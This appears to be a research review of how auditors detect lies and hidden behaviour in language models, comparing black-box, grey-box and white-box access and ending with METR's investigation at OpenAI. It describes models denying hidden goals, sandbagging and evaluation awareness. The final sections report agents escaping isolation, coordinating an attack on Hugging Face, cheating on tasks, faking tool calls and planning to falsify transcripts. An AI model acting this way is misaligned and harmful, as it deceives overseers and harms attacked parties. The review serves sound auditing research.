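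This is largely fact-checking, so the judge's own knowledge matters, and it suits lies such as one fine-tuned Gemma's claim that Somalia is a type of pasta. In the first week, the team yy reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 in the black-box track, higher than any white-box entry that week. EleutherAI had 0.71 at the time. The organisers later disqualified yy's entry for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed.

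A judge can sometimes detect a lie even when the suspect's reply contains no evidence of one. EleutherAI selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply is a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Three judges from different model families distinguished the lies from the true replies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question correctly predicted lies better, with an AUROC of about 0.82, presumably because models learn from much of the same text and tend to know the same things. Using another model's knowledge this way would fail for a secret that only the suspect knows.

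### What the white-box entries measured

EleutherAI's white-box detector scored only 0.019 higher than its black-box one, and most of what it added did not involve reading activations. It combined the black-box method's score with a second score, weighted equally. To get the second score, the researchers showed the suspect model its own conversation as if it were auditing another model, asked whether the final reply was accurate and honest, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This requires only token probabilities, so it is grey-box access in the terms used earlier.

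The detector also included one linear probe on the suspect's activations. EleutherAI's probes had been so unreliable that it used this one only when the conversation involved tools and the judge had found no factual claims to check. The scores in the table are therefore very little evidence of how much activations contributed.

On Notus, nearly all of the white-box gain came from the Qwen models, whose AUROC rose from 0.872 to 0.932. Gemma's AUROC rose by 0.012, and Nemotron's fell by 0.018. This fits EleutherAI's observation that Qwen 3.5 27B was very good at judging its own conversations when they appeared to be another model's, while Gemma and Nemotron were not.

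It is unclear whether the white-box detectors were reading the lying Qwen models or the original ones. *Aletheia's Quest* supplied many of its lying models as adapters for the original models. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), which tests a different detector on the competition's held-out data, says it is unknown whether these adapters were switched on for Qwen in the official white-box readings, because of a fix to the starter kit on 22 July. If they were off, a detector would have received the original Qwen's hidden states as it processed another model's lie.

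Another entry, Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe*, deliberately reads activations from layer 23 of the trusted judge instead of from the suspect. The judge computes those activations from the transcript using its own weights, so they can't reveal anything about the suspect that isn't in the transcript, though the probe might still be a good lie detector.

Another team, SAIN Groningen, overtook EleutherAI on the last day. It scored about 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track, again a gap of about 0.02. Its detector used a fine-tuned model, a single pass and extensive prompting.

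All of these are validation scores, and teams could submit a new version every 30 minutes, so they had many chances to tune their detectors to these two datasets. EleutherAI tried about 290 detector modules. The rules base the final ranking on average AUROC over held-out test sets, which may contain kinds of lie that neither validation set covers.

### Denials of a hidden goal

Fact-checking is less useful when a model lies about itself. *Telling FIBS* (2026) studies this case with eight models, each with a hidden goal. A model lies when it denies its own goal and tells the truth when it denies another model's goal. After each denial, the researchers left out the model's reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They compared three methods: an Activation Oracle, a probe trained on each model's activations, and the model's own answer.

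| Method | Median AUROC | Lies caught at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | 0.94 | 43% |
| Probe | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model's own answer | 0.91 | 39% |

The activation methods were hardly better than asking the model. The high AUROCs overstate how useful all three methods would be in practice. If 10 out of 1,000 denials were lies, the oracle would catch about four of them and wrongly flag about 20 honest replies. The model's own answers would do almost as well. On a model that deliberately underperforms at maths, four types of probe reached AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.64.

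Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that existing models trained to lie often don't believe the opposite of what they say. A detector that misses their "lies" may therefore not be wrong, and one that flags them may be responding to something else. They built 13 models that state their hidden behaviour in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been instructed to lie.

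A judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison favours the judge, because the researchers had used the reasoning to verify what the models believed. A fairer test would use models that lie without writing down what they believe, but it would be hard to establish that those models were lying.

### Tools tested one at a time

An auditor who has a model's weights can prefill its replies, run raw completions and read its activations in the same session. AuditBench never gave the agent more than one extra tool, so its scores compare tools rather than levels of access. An auditor can always ignore the activations, so white-box access can do harm only by wasting time or causing confusion. When a white-box tool lowered the agent's score, the agent would have done better without it. AuditBench didn't test how much an Activation Oracle would add for an agent that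 already had scaffolded text completion. Aletheia's Quest did let white-box entrants combine everything, and the leading teams gained about 0.02.

The best behavioural tools in these trials also need more access than many closed services provide. Scaffolded text completion requires raw completion, and user persona sampling requires control over the text that marks the start of a user's message. Prefilling is no longer available on recent Claude models. The relevant AuditBench score for an auditor limited to an ordinary chat interface is 35.5%, and the Activation Oracle looks worthwhile by comparison, at least on the easiest group of models.

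However, a developer can provide raw completion and prefilling without revealing any weights or activations. The results from Cywiński and colleagues and from AuditBench both suggest that a company wanting to help outside auditors while giving up as little as possible should start with these two kinds of access.

### Planted secrets and natural ones

This advice depends on whether real hidden behaviours resemble the planted ones, and raw completion may lead partly because of how the behaviours were planted. Half of the models in AuditBench learned their behaviour from documents that describe it. In raw completion, the model continues a plain document, so it may reproduce something like its training data. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 86.6% of runs with document-trained models that had not had KTO, and on 82.6% of runs with those that had. Its average over all four groups was 58.0%,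 so it must have succeeded on only about 31% of runs with the conversation-trained models. A model that developed an unwanted behaviour by accident would probably not have been trained on thousands of documents describing it.

Activation methods may also work better on planted behaviours. The white-box tools in AuditBench helped only with document-trained models, and the corrected Taboo result shows that narrow training can easily inflate a reading. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find. Both kinds of tool helped least with the conversation-trained models with KTO, where nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

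Nobody knows which of these groups is most like a model that has acquired a hidden behaviour without anyone intending it. To score a trial, researchers need to know what the hidden behaviour is, and usually they know only because they planted it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a fault that nobody had planted, unexpected language switches in Claude Opus 4.6, but their case study did not include a comparison with a behavioural auditor.

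## What activations cannot show without the model's outputs

In most of these trials, the researchers who read activations could also see what the target wrote. Suppose instead that an observer has a set of prompts and their hidden states up to layer 40 of Llama 3.3 70B, but no outputs. The hidden states stop at layer 40 because the last layer's activations would reveal the next-token probabilities.

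This observer can use labelled prompts to train a probe for any property of the text that the hidden states encode, such as its language. The observer may also be able to tell what a narrow fine-tuning was about, given the same states from an earlier version of the model. But the states do not show what the remaining forty layers do with this information.

A model's hidden states up to layer 40 depend only on the prompt and the weights up to that layer, while its output also depends on the later weights. Two models that differ only in the later weights therefore have identical hidden states up to layer 40 on every prompt, even when their outputs differ. Any method that uses only those states gives the same result for both.

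### Presence and use

Two toy loan models illustrate the problem. Each has a hidden state of two numbers. The first is 1 for a Spanish application and −1 for an English one, and the second is an income score. The models differ only in the matrix rows that turn the state into logits, so a Spanish application with an income score of 2 has the state (1, 2) in both.

| | Row for "approve" | Row for "decline" | Logits for (1, 2) | Logits for (−1, 2) |
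|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 2 and −2 | 2 and −2 |
| Model B | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) | 5 and −5 | −1 and 1 |

A probe on the first number in the hidden state identifies the application's language perfectly in both models. Model A ignores the language, while model B approves the application in Spanish and would decline the same one in English. The probe's accuracy shows only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it.

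*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the same difference within a single real model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues gave it short passages in Spanish and other languages, followed by various tasks. For the Spanish passages, they used the Jacobian lens and found the word "Spanish" in the hidden states about equally often whatever the task. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states over the question.

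| Task | Original answer | Answer after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first two tasks changed to match the replacement in nearly every trial, while the answers to the other two hardly changed. Continuing the passage in Spanish requires the model to use the passage's language in some form, but does not depend on the representation that the lens reads. "Spanish" is therefore an accurate reading in all four tasks, but it helps explain the answer in only two.

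A model can also use information that a reading does not show. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue text with lines of a regular width, it broke its lines in about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the readings at twenty positions, and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

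### Replacing "spider" with "ant"

Researchers can use causal intervention to test whether a model uses a representation. In the best-known example from the same work, Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues then exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the hidden state. The lens has one direction for each word, vₛ for "spider" and vₜ for "ant". With these two directions as the columns of a matrix V, the edit is

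c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which gives the amount of each direction in the state, and σ swaps the two amounts. Suppose "spider" is (1, 0, 0), "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the hidden state is (3.3, 0.4, 5). The state equals 3 × "spider" plus 0.5 × "ant" plus (0, 0, 5), so c = (3, 0.5). After the swap, it contains 0.5 × "spider" and 3 × "ant", which gives (2.3, 2.4, 5). The third number stays the same because it is 0 in both word directions.

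The researchers made this edit at every token position and let the model finish its computation. The answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. The prompt still described an animal that spins webs, so the edit must have caused the change.

The "spider" direction might contain a trace of "8", so the edit could have changed the answer directly, without the model working out how many legs an ant has. To check this, the researchers compared edits to the animal with edits to the number at different depths. Edits to intermediate concepts such as the animal took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17%. This suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number.

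On 50 similar questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A failed swap is harder to interpret than a successful one. Swaps of number words often failed, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may do arithmetic on small numbers elsewhere or may represent them along directions that do not match the lens.

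Interventions can also show which part of a representation affects the answer. For 90 questions, the researchers built a probe for the unstated step by averaging hidden states from prompts that implied it. They split each probe into a part made from at most 25 lens directions, which held roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also held the lens directions for the unstated step at their original values, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of trials. Reading the activations alone would have given no reason to expect the smaller part to matter more.

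These tests require permission to edit activations and see the resulting output. An observer who could edit activations but not see the answer might find that later hidden states had changed, but would not know whether the answer had changed too. An observer who could see answers but not edit activations could instead change the question to ask about an animal that builds anthills. The model would answer 6, but that would not show whether it had represented an ant as an intermediate step.

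### Steering gender and race in simulated decisions

The same kind of test can show that a decision depends on something it should ignore. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) used it to look for gender and racial bias in four simulated decisions. In one, a language model rated 1,000 loan applicants from a German dataset as good or bad credit risks, and the researchers recorded the probability of "Bad" relative to "Good".

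In an ordinary input-output test, they changed only the applicant's stated gender. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of "Bad" was on average 0.69 percentage points higher for men. They then set the stated gender to "unknown" and changed gender inside the model:

h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

The researchers had found the gender direction v using a separate collection of gendered sentences, and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. Subtracting ρv̂ removes the hidden state's existing gender signal. The coefficient λ then runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. They fitted a straight line to the model's probabilities and used its slope to measure bias.

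For Llama, the slope was −5.11 percentage points, so "Bad" became less likely as the representation became more feminine. The slope is not on quite the same scale as the 0.69, because it measures the change for one unit of λ. The full range from masculine to feminine is two units, so the fitted line implies a difference of about ten points between the extremes.

A steered hidden state may be unlike any that a real application would produce, so the researchers also checked whether ordinary text could produce the bias. They removed the stated gender and gave each applicant a first name, using American records of how many girls and boys received each name. The table shows the results in percentage points. Negative numbers mean that men were more likely to get a "Bad" rating. The last column uses only names given almost entirely to one sex.

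| Model | Stated gender | Steering | Most strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

The tests with names support the steering result for Llama and the direction of the bias in Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance. They also show that a behavioural tester could have found both effects with the right prompts. But the match for Llama depends heavily on which names the researchers use. When they included names for which up to a tenth of bearers are of the other sex, the figure shrank from −4.26 to −1.26. This drop suggests that the most strongly gendered names may also differ from the others in other ways, such as how common they are.

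The researchers did not repeat this check for their simulated trials, in which models had to convict or acquit a defendant based on a short statement. The results of these trials conflict. Steering towards a Black identity raised the conviction rate of all four models, by about 2 to 20 points. But when the prompt stated the defendant's race, the models convicted Black defendants less often than white ones, by about 6 to 15 points. Safety training may have made the models cautious about explicit mentions of race, or the race direction, which came from differences in dialect, may capture something other than race. A second race direction, from a different dataset, also raised conviction rates, though for the legal model Saul-7B the increase was 4.62 points rather than 19.66. To find out how defendants would be treated in practice, researchers would need the models' outputs on realistic cases.

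### Where a probe's labels come from

Interpreting a probe's score requires labelled examples. Labelling a reply requires the model's outputs, and labelling it a lie, for example, also requires evidence of what the model believes. An observer without the outputs could label a prompt as deceptive because it tells the model to lie, but would not know whether the model obeyed.

Even good labels establish what a probe's score means only for data like the training examples. In an invented example, a probe trained to detect lies has learned a direction that measures how hesitant a reply is. Lies in its training data score 0.7 and 0.8 and honest replies score 0.2 and 0.3, so a high score indicates a lie. In new data, confident lies score 0.2 and 0.4, while honest but uncertain replies score 0.6 and 0.9. The direction still measures hesitation, but the probe now ranks every honest reply as more deceptive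 than every lie.

One of the baseline probes in Aletheia's Quest had an AUROC of 0.338 on new data. Reversing its scores would have raised this to 0.662, but deciding to reverse them requires labelled examples from that data.

A probe can also predict a label correctly by detecting something other than what the label names. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained to hide one of five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"). Linear probes on their hidden states identified the word more than 98% of the time, even when the prompt was an unrelated question such as "What is 15 times 27?" This accuracy does not establish that the models were always thinking about their secret words.

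Hidden states from the same 20 models appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could have learned to recognise each model by some side effect of its fine-tuning instead of detecting the secret word. Probes trained on one version of the models also worked well on other versions with the same secrets, which makes this explanation less likely for prompts about the word game. That test did not include unrelated questions, so it remains unclear what the probes detected in the models' hidden states on those questions.

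### Refusals and prompts that nobody ran

Hidden states exist only for text that someone has run through the model. An observer whose prompts all give the year as 2023 records no activations from the sleeper agent's triggered behaviour, however many layers they record. Someone with the weights can run more prompts, but has to guess which ones matter, just as a behavioural tester does.

Asking directly about a secret may not help. Half of the 20 Qwen models were cooperative and gave hints about their word. The other half were strict and had additional training to refuse attempts to extract it. The researchers gave hidden states from the models' replies to an Activation Oracle trained only on the original Qwen. The table shows how often its answer contained the right word, as a range across the secret words and two mixtures of training data.

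| What the target was doing | Cooperative models | Strict models |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a request for a hint | 71–96% | 26–56% |
| Responding to a demand to reveal the word | 30–77% | 0–3% |
| Processing a fixed neutral reply, such as "I understand." | 34–98% | 0–13% |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% |

A hint's text alone can reveal the secret word, but the text of the neutral replies cannot, because their wording is the same for every secret.

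The strict models refused more than 90% of demands to reveal the word, and the oracle recovered almost nothing from these replies. One possible explanation is that a model can refuse without retrieving its secret, as Cywiński and colleagues suggest for their own Taboo models. A version of the logit lens, applied to the average difference between each fine-tuned model and the original, gives this explanation some support. For the strict "wave" models with no ordinary chat in their training data, it ranked "wave" second among 152,000 tokens when they responded to requests for hints, but about 76,000th, roughly what chance would give, when they responded to demands. The word could still be present in a form that neither the lens nor the oracle can read.

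Seeing the model's replies would help an observer decide what a failed reading means. If the model refused, the observer should try another prompt. If it gave an accurate hint and the oracle still found nothing, the oracle is probably at fault. Without the replies, the observer may be unable to tell these cases apart.

### Oracles that miss words and verbalisers that invent details

An auditor might expect an oracle to read a fine-tuned model better after training on that model's activations. In the Qwen experiments, the opposite happened. The researchers trained additional oracles on activations from the secret-keeping models, using the same questions and answers as for the original oracle. They then tested all the oracles on replies to requests for hints. For cooperative models with no ordinary chat in their training data, the average results were:

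- **Oracle trained on the original Qwen:** 94% of answers contained the right word.
- **Oracle trained on a model with a different secret:** 71%.
- **Oracle trained on a model with the same secret:** 35%.

For the strict models, the corresponding figures were 44%, 39% and 37%, so the effect was much smaller.

The cause may be that the secret was present throughout an oracle's training activations but was almost never the right answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it. An oracle does worse on the secret of the model it was trained on, even when the target has more than one secret. On a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" an average probability of 0.011, while an oracle trained on a "moon" model gave it 0.069. For "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave a probability of 0.239 and the "moon" oracle gave 0.143.

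The oracles kept some of the information. When the researchers removed the effect of fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 of an oracle, the right word became 1.5 to 3 times as likely. But the oracle's confidence is a poor sign of the problem. On hints about "leaf", the oracle trained on the same secret gave its preferred answer an average probability of 0.86, but gave "leaf" only 0.28. An auditor could guard against this by also using an oracle trained on the original model, if someone has kept the original.

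These blind spots arose unintentionally, but researchers have also led models to mislead both behavioural audits and audits that read activations.

Verbalisers can make the opposite mistake and add things that are not there, either by filling gaps from their own knowledge or by inventing details of the text. For example, a Natural Language Autoencoder wrongly reported that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal chronicles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and that their rate stayed about the same throughout training.

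The researchers could identify these errors because they had the text. A claim about what the model is thinking, such as that it suspects a test, can't be checked against a text. The researchers also removed individual claims from a description and measured how much worse the reconstructor rebuilt the hidden state. On average, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the results were too noisy to show reliably whether any single claim was true. Even a reliable version of this check would show only that the claim matched something in the hidden state. To find out whether that affected the model's output, a researcher would still have to change the state and look at the output.

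## Closed models: substitutes for activations and supervised access

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so outsiders can't compute those models' hidden states. Outsiders can look for a substitute, such as an open model or the closed model's self-reports. Otherwise, the company has to supply the activations, or readings of them, under conditions it sets.

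### Open models as stand-ins

An outsider who wants to know how a closed model processes a prompt can run the same prompt through an open model and read that model's activations instead. These activations depend on the open model's weights, not the closed model's, so they provide no more information about a particular closed model than a text-only control does.

Open models are more useful as stand-ins when the closed model's outputs can confirm the result. Casper and colleagues describe attacks in which researchers use an open model's gradients to find a prompt that makes it misbehave, then send the same prompt to a closed model. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method. If the closed model misbehaves too, the attack has worked, even if the two models compute their replies differently. The closed model's outputs can't confirm a reading of hidden states,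 such as "the model suspects a test", in the same way.

A better argument for stand-ins is that different models may arrange concepts in similar ways, and there is some evidence that they do. Under the conditions described earlier, two models with the same output distributions have final representations that differ only by a linear map. Researchers have also passed hidden states between two sizes of Vicuna.

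Even if an open and a closed model arrange concepts the same way, the open model alone does not reveal what the closed one is representing. Suppose an open model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0.8, 0.6). A closed model has the same geometry rotated 90 degrees, so "cat" is (0, 1) and "dog" is (−0.6, 0.8). The distance between the two words is about 0.63 in both models. An outsider who assumes the geometry is shared can predict this distance, but not the closed model's coordinates or which word it is representing at a given moment.

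If the outsider had some of the closed model's vectors, they could look for the rotation that lines up the two models. Jha and colleagues (2025) translate between the embedding spaces of different models, which could help someone who already has a company's vectors to interpret them. But their method needs those vectors as input and can't produce them from the model's replies.

A model can fail to read activations from another model family even when it is given the right vectors. Li and colleagues trained Ministral 8B to answer questions about activations from Llama 3.1 8B, using the six fact-extraction tasks described earlier. The table compares Ministral with a copy of Llama trained for the same purpose. Both read layer 15.

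| Fact to name | Llama reading Llama | Ministral reading Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Dish's country | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Athlete's position | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Product's maker | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Star's constellation | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Ministral named 85% of the currencies when it received the text itself, so it had learned the facts but could not produce them from Llama's activations. Patchscopes, with a learned map between the two models, averaged only 0.08 with Ministral as the reader, but it also averaged only 0.12 with Llama at the same setting, so the comparison provides little evidence about translation.

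Li and colleagues tried only one pair of layers across families, and another training method might have worked, so their result doesn't show that the two models have different geometries. But they had Llama's real activations, and an outsider studying a closed model doesn't have that model's activations.

### The model's own account

An outsider can also read what the model writes about itself, which can be very informative for reasoning models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing remarks about being evaluated raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This causal test uses only text, but the evaluator must be able to edit the reasoning, which an ordinary interface does not allow.

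The reasoning may also leave things out. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic used probes and a verbaliser on Claude Mythos Preview and found unstated evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. The two rates come from different kinds of measurement, and any false positives from the probes or verbaliser would exaggerate the gap.

Asking the model directly works well in some settings and not at all in others. In *Telling FIBS*, the models' own answers detected false denials about as well as a probe did. EleutherAI reports a mean AUROC of 0.513 for a self-evaluation baseline in Aletheia's Quest, hardly better than guessing. An outsider would therefore have to check a model's self-reports on cases with known answers before relying on them.

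In 2025 and 2026, researchers also tested introspection by adding the direction for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's hidden states and asking whether it detected an unusual thought. They count a hit when the model reports the inserted concept, and a false alarm when it reports one although they inserted nothing.

A low false-alarm rate matters most when the thing in question is rare. Suppose that a model has a hit rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 2% (invented figures). If the researchers insert a concept in half of the trials, the share of reports that are correct is

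(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.91

If an outsider uses the same model's reports to look for something that occurs in 1% of conversations, the share is

(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.09

The inserted direction may also cause the answer without any introspection, since adding the direction for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread". The evidence is better if the model reports something unusual before it names the concept. Researchers still need to check that the insertion doesn't just make the model say yes to everything, for instance by asking unrelated questions whose answer is no.

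These experiments require write access to the activations, so an outsider can't run them on a closed model and has to rely on the developer's figures. A model that detects a strong artificial addition to its activations may still misreport its ordinary states.

### Sending code to the model

In remote execution, the weights stay on a server. Researchers send code, and the server runs it on the model and returns the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which offers this kind of access to open models, helped run Aletheia's Quest. According to EleutherAI, teams submitted detectors to the organisers' system, where detectors in the white-box track could read the activations of models with up to 120 billion parameters. Each detector had no internet access and had 30 minutes to return a score and a yes-or-no decision for each of 400 transcripts.

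A company could run a similar system for a closed model. Casper and colleagues discuss a version in which auditors develop their tests with complete access to a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to run on the real ones. This makes it easier to write working code for a model that nobody outside the company can inspect. But a probe fitted to the mock model would probably not work on the real one, so the submitted code has to train a new probe on the server.

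Anyone who doubts a remote result from an open model can download the weights and repeat the computation. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, so they have to trust that the server is running the same weights as the public product. They can partly check this by sending the same prompts to both and comparing the outputs. A mismatch would reveal a problem, but a match would show only that the two models behave alike on those prompts, since their hidden states could still differ.

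A company is more likely to serve the wrong model by mistake than as an elaborate deception. In Aletheia's Quest, it was unclear whether the adapters that made Qwen lie were switched on during the white-box readings. Comparing outputs would probably settle a question like that, since the original model and the lying one should answer differently.

Developers have a real security reason to limit what such a server returns. Suppose one step in a model multiplies a pair of activations by a secret matrix. An outsider sees that the step turns (1, 1) into (5, 12) and (1, 2) into (7, 19). Subtracting the first pair from the second shows that it turns (0, 1) into (2, 7), so it must turn (1, 0) into (3, 5). The outsider now has the whole matrix:

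W = [3 5; 2 7]

Giving an auditor the products of weights and activations can reveal the weights. For a matrix that takes 8,192 inputs, 8,192 independent examples are enough to recover them. Llama 3.3 70B processes that many tokens in about 32,000 characters of English. Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of leak and consider it less risky to share a small subset of the weights themselves.

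The attack requires exact activations from immediately before and after the same matrix. Hidden states from the residual stream are harder to exploit because attention and nonlinear functions come between them. A developer could reduce the risk by returning states from only one layer, or only a probe's scores. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which developers can object to particular requests and someone adjudicates. Activations computed from users' conversations also put privacy at risk because they can reveal the text.

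### Readings taken by the developer

The developer can also run the tools itself and publish the results, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. This exposes the least confidential information, but outsiders can check only whether the conclusions follow from the published figures and whether the public model behaves as those figures suggest. They can't verify the readings themselves or find out whether the company left out less favourable ones.

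Researchers who can't access a closed model's activations can sometimes test a method on an open model instead. Jakkli and colleagues found many of the weaknesses of Activation Oracles this way. But a method's accuracy on Qwen3 is only a rough guide to its accuracy on a larger model from another company.

A blind trial would be a better check. If a developer offers fine-tuning, an outsider could train 20 copies of the closed model, each to hide a different word, and ask the developer to identify the words from the copies' activations. The developer would have to agree not to look at the training data or question the copies. A tool that got no information from the activations would be right about 5% of the time. The weights would stay with the developer during the trial. However, success with planted secrets might not carry over to natural ones.

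Apollo Research wants companies to give outside evaluators access to intermediate activations by default whenever evaluation awareness can reasonably be suspected. It also proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

Anthropic suppressed representations of evaluation awareness inside Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found that some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. One of Apollo Research's proposals is to let outsiders query models steered in this way, without showing them any activations. Outsiders could then measure the change in behaviour themselves, but would have to trust the developer's account of what the steering suppressed.

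Apollo Research evaluates models for the leading AI companies, so it would benefit from these rules. Its claim that training suppresses outputs more easily than activations is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. The oracles recovered almost nothing when the strict Qwen models refused to reveal their secret words.

### Evaluators on the premises

An evaluator working at the company's offices could use the weights without taking a copy away. Casper and colleagues recommend such secure research environments for full white-box access. They compare them to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. An evaluator on site could choose new prompts after each reading and repeat a surprising result, which is harder when the developer runs the tools. The evaluator would still need access to the company's deployment records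 to verify that the weights are the deployed ones.

Recent arrangements have mostly provided text, documents and conversations with staff. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The access included the models' raw chains of thought.

In July and August 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors its agents. The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* that they could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI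 could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

This kind of access can answer questions that activations can't, such as whether a company's monitoring system records everything its agents do. In a June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that if future models appear to behave much better, they may have learned to evade detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to internal systems. Such access could include training and monitoring records as well as activations.

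### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The most detailed example of supervised access so far is the investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got past the controls meant to isolate them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

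Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the message board. They could also question OpenAI's researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research model that about 95% of the agents were instances of. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

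The transcripts were still enough for METR to establish, without activations, that the agents had coordinated and had tried to conceal what they were doing. Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, and they wrote openly about how to cheat. They also discussed how to falsify the transcripts, because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read them.

The investigators could also test how complete their data was. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, which could have missed relevant agents. After the investigators pointed out the limitations of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. From the results, they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for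 well over 95% of the board's activity.

They had to take OpenAI's word on other points. They had no direct access to the company's infrastructure, so OpenAI retrieved the data they requested. OpenAI also attested that the transcripts were unredacted.

The transcripts were not fully reliable. At least 96 contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command while the machine ran another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should print "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes METR found were small and obvious, though it could not rule out subtler ones.

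There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, calling the AI analysis "very credulous".

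Running the main model would probably have helped the investigators more than reading its activations. They could have restarted an agent just before it joined the attack, removed the other agents' messages, and counted how often it still joined. This would have helped show whether the agents treated those messages as instructions, which the report leaves open. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run all the models involved and reproduce the behaviour. METR also wants them to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents.

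OpenAI had good reason to be cautious about reproducing the attack, which would mean giving tools to a model that had already helped break into two companies' systems. Reading activations from a saved transcript would be safer, because the model only processes existing text and takes no new actions. An investigator could, for example, use a probe to test whether the model represented the other agents' messages as authorised. Nobody has shown that such a probe would be reliable on this model, and it would need labelled examples. Some transcripts also have gaps, and the recomputed hidden states would be wrong wherever the model had text that the transcript lacks.

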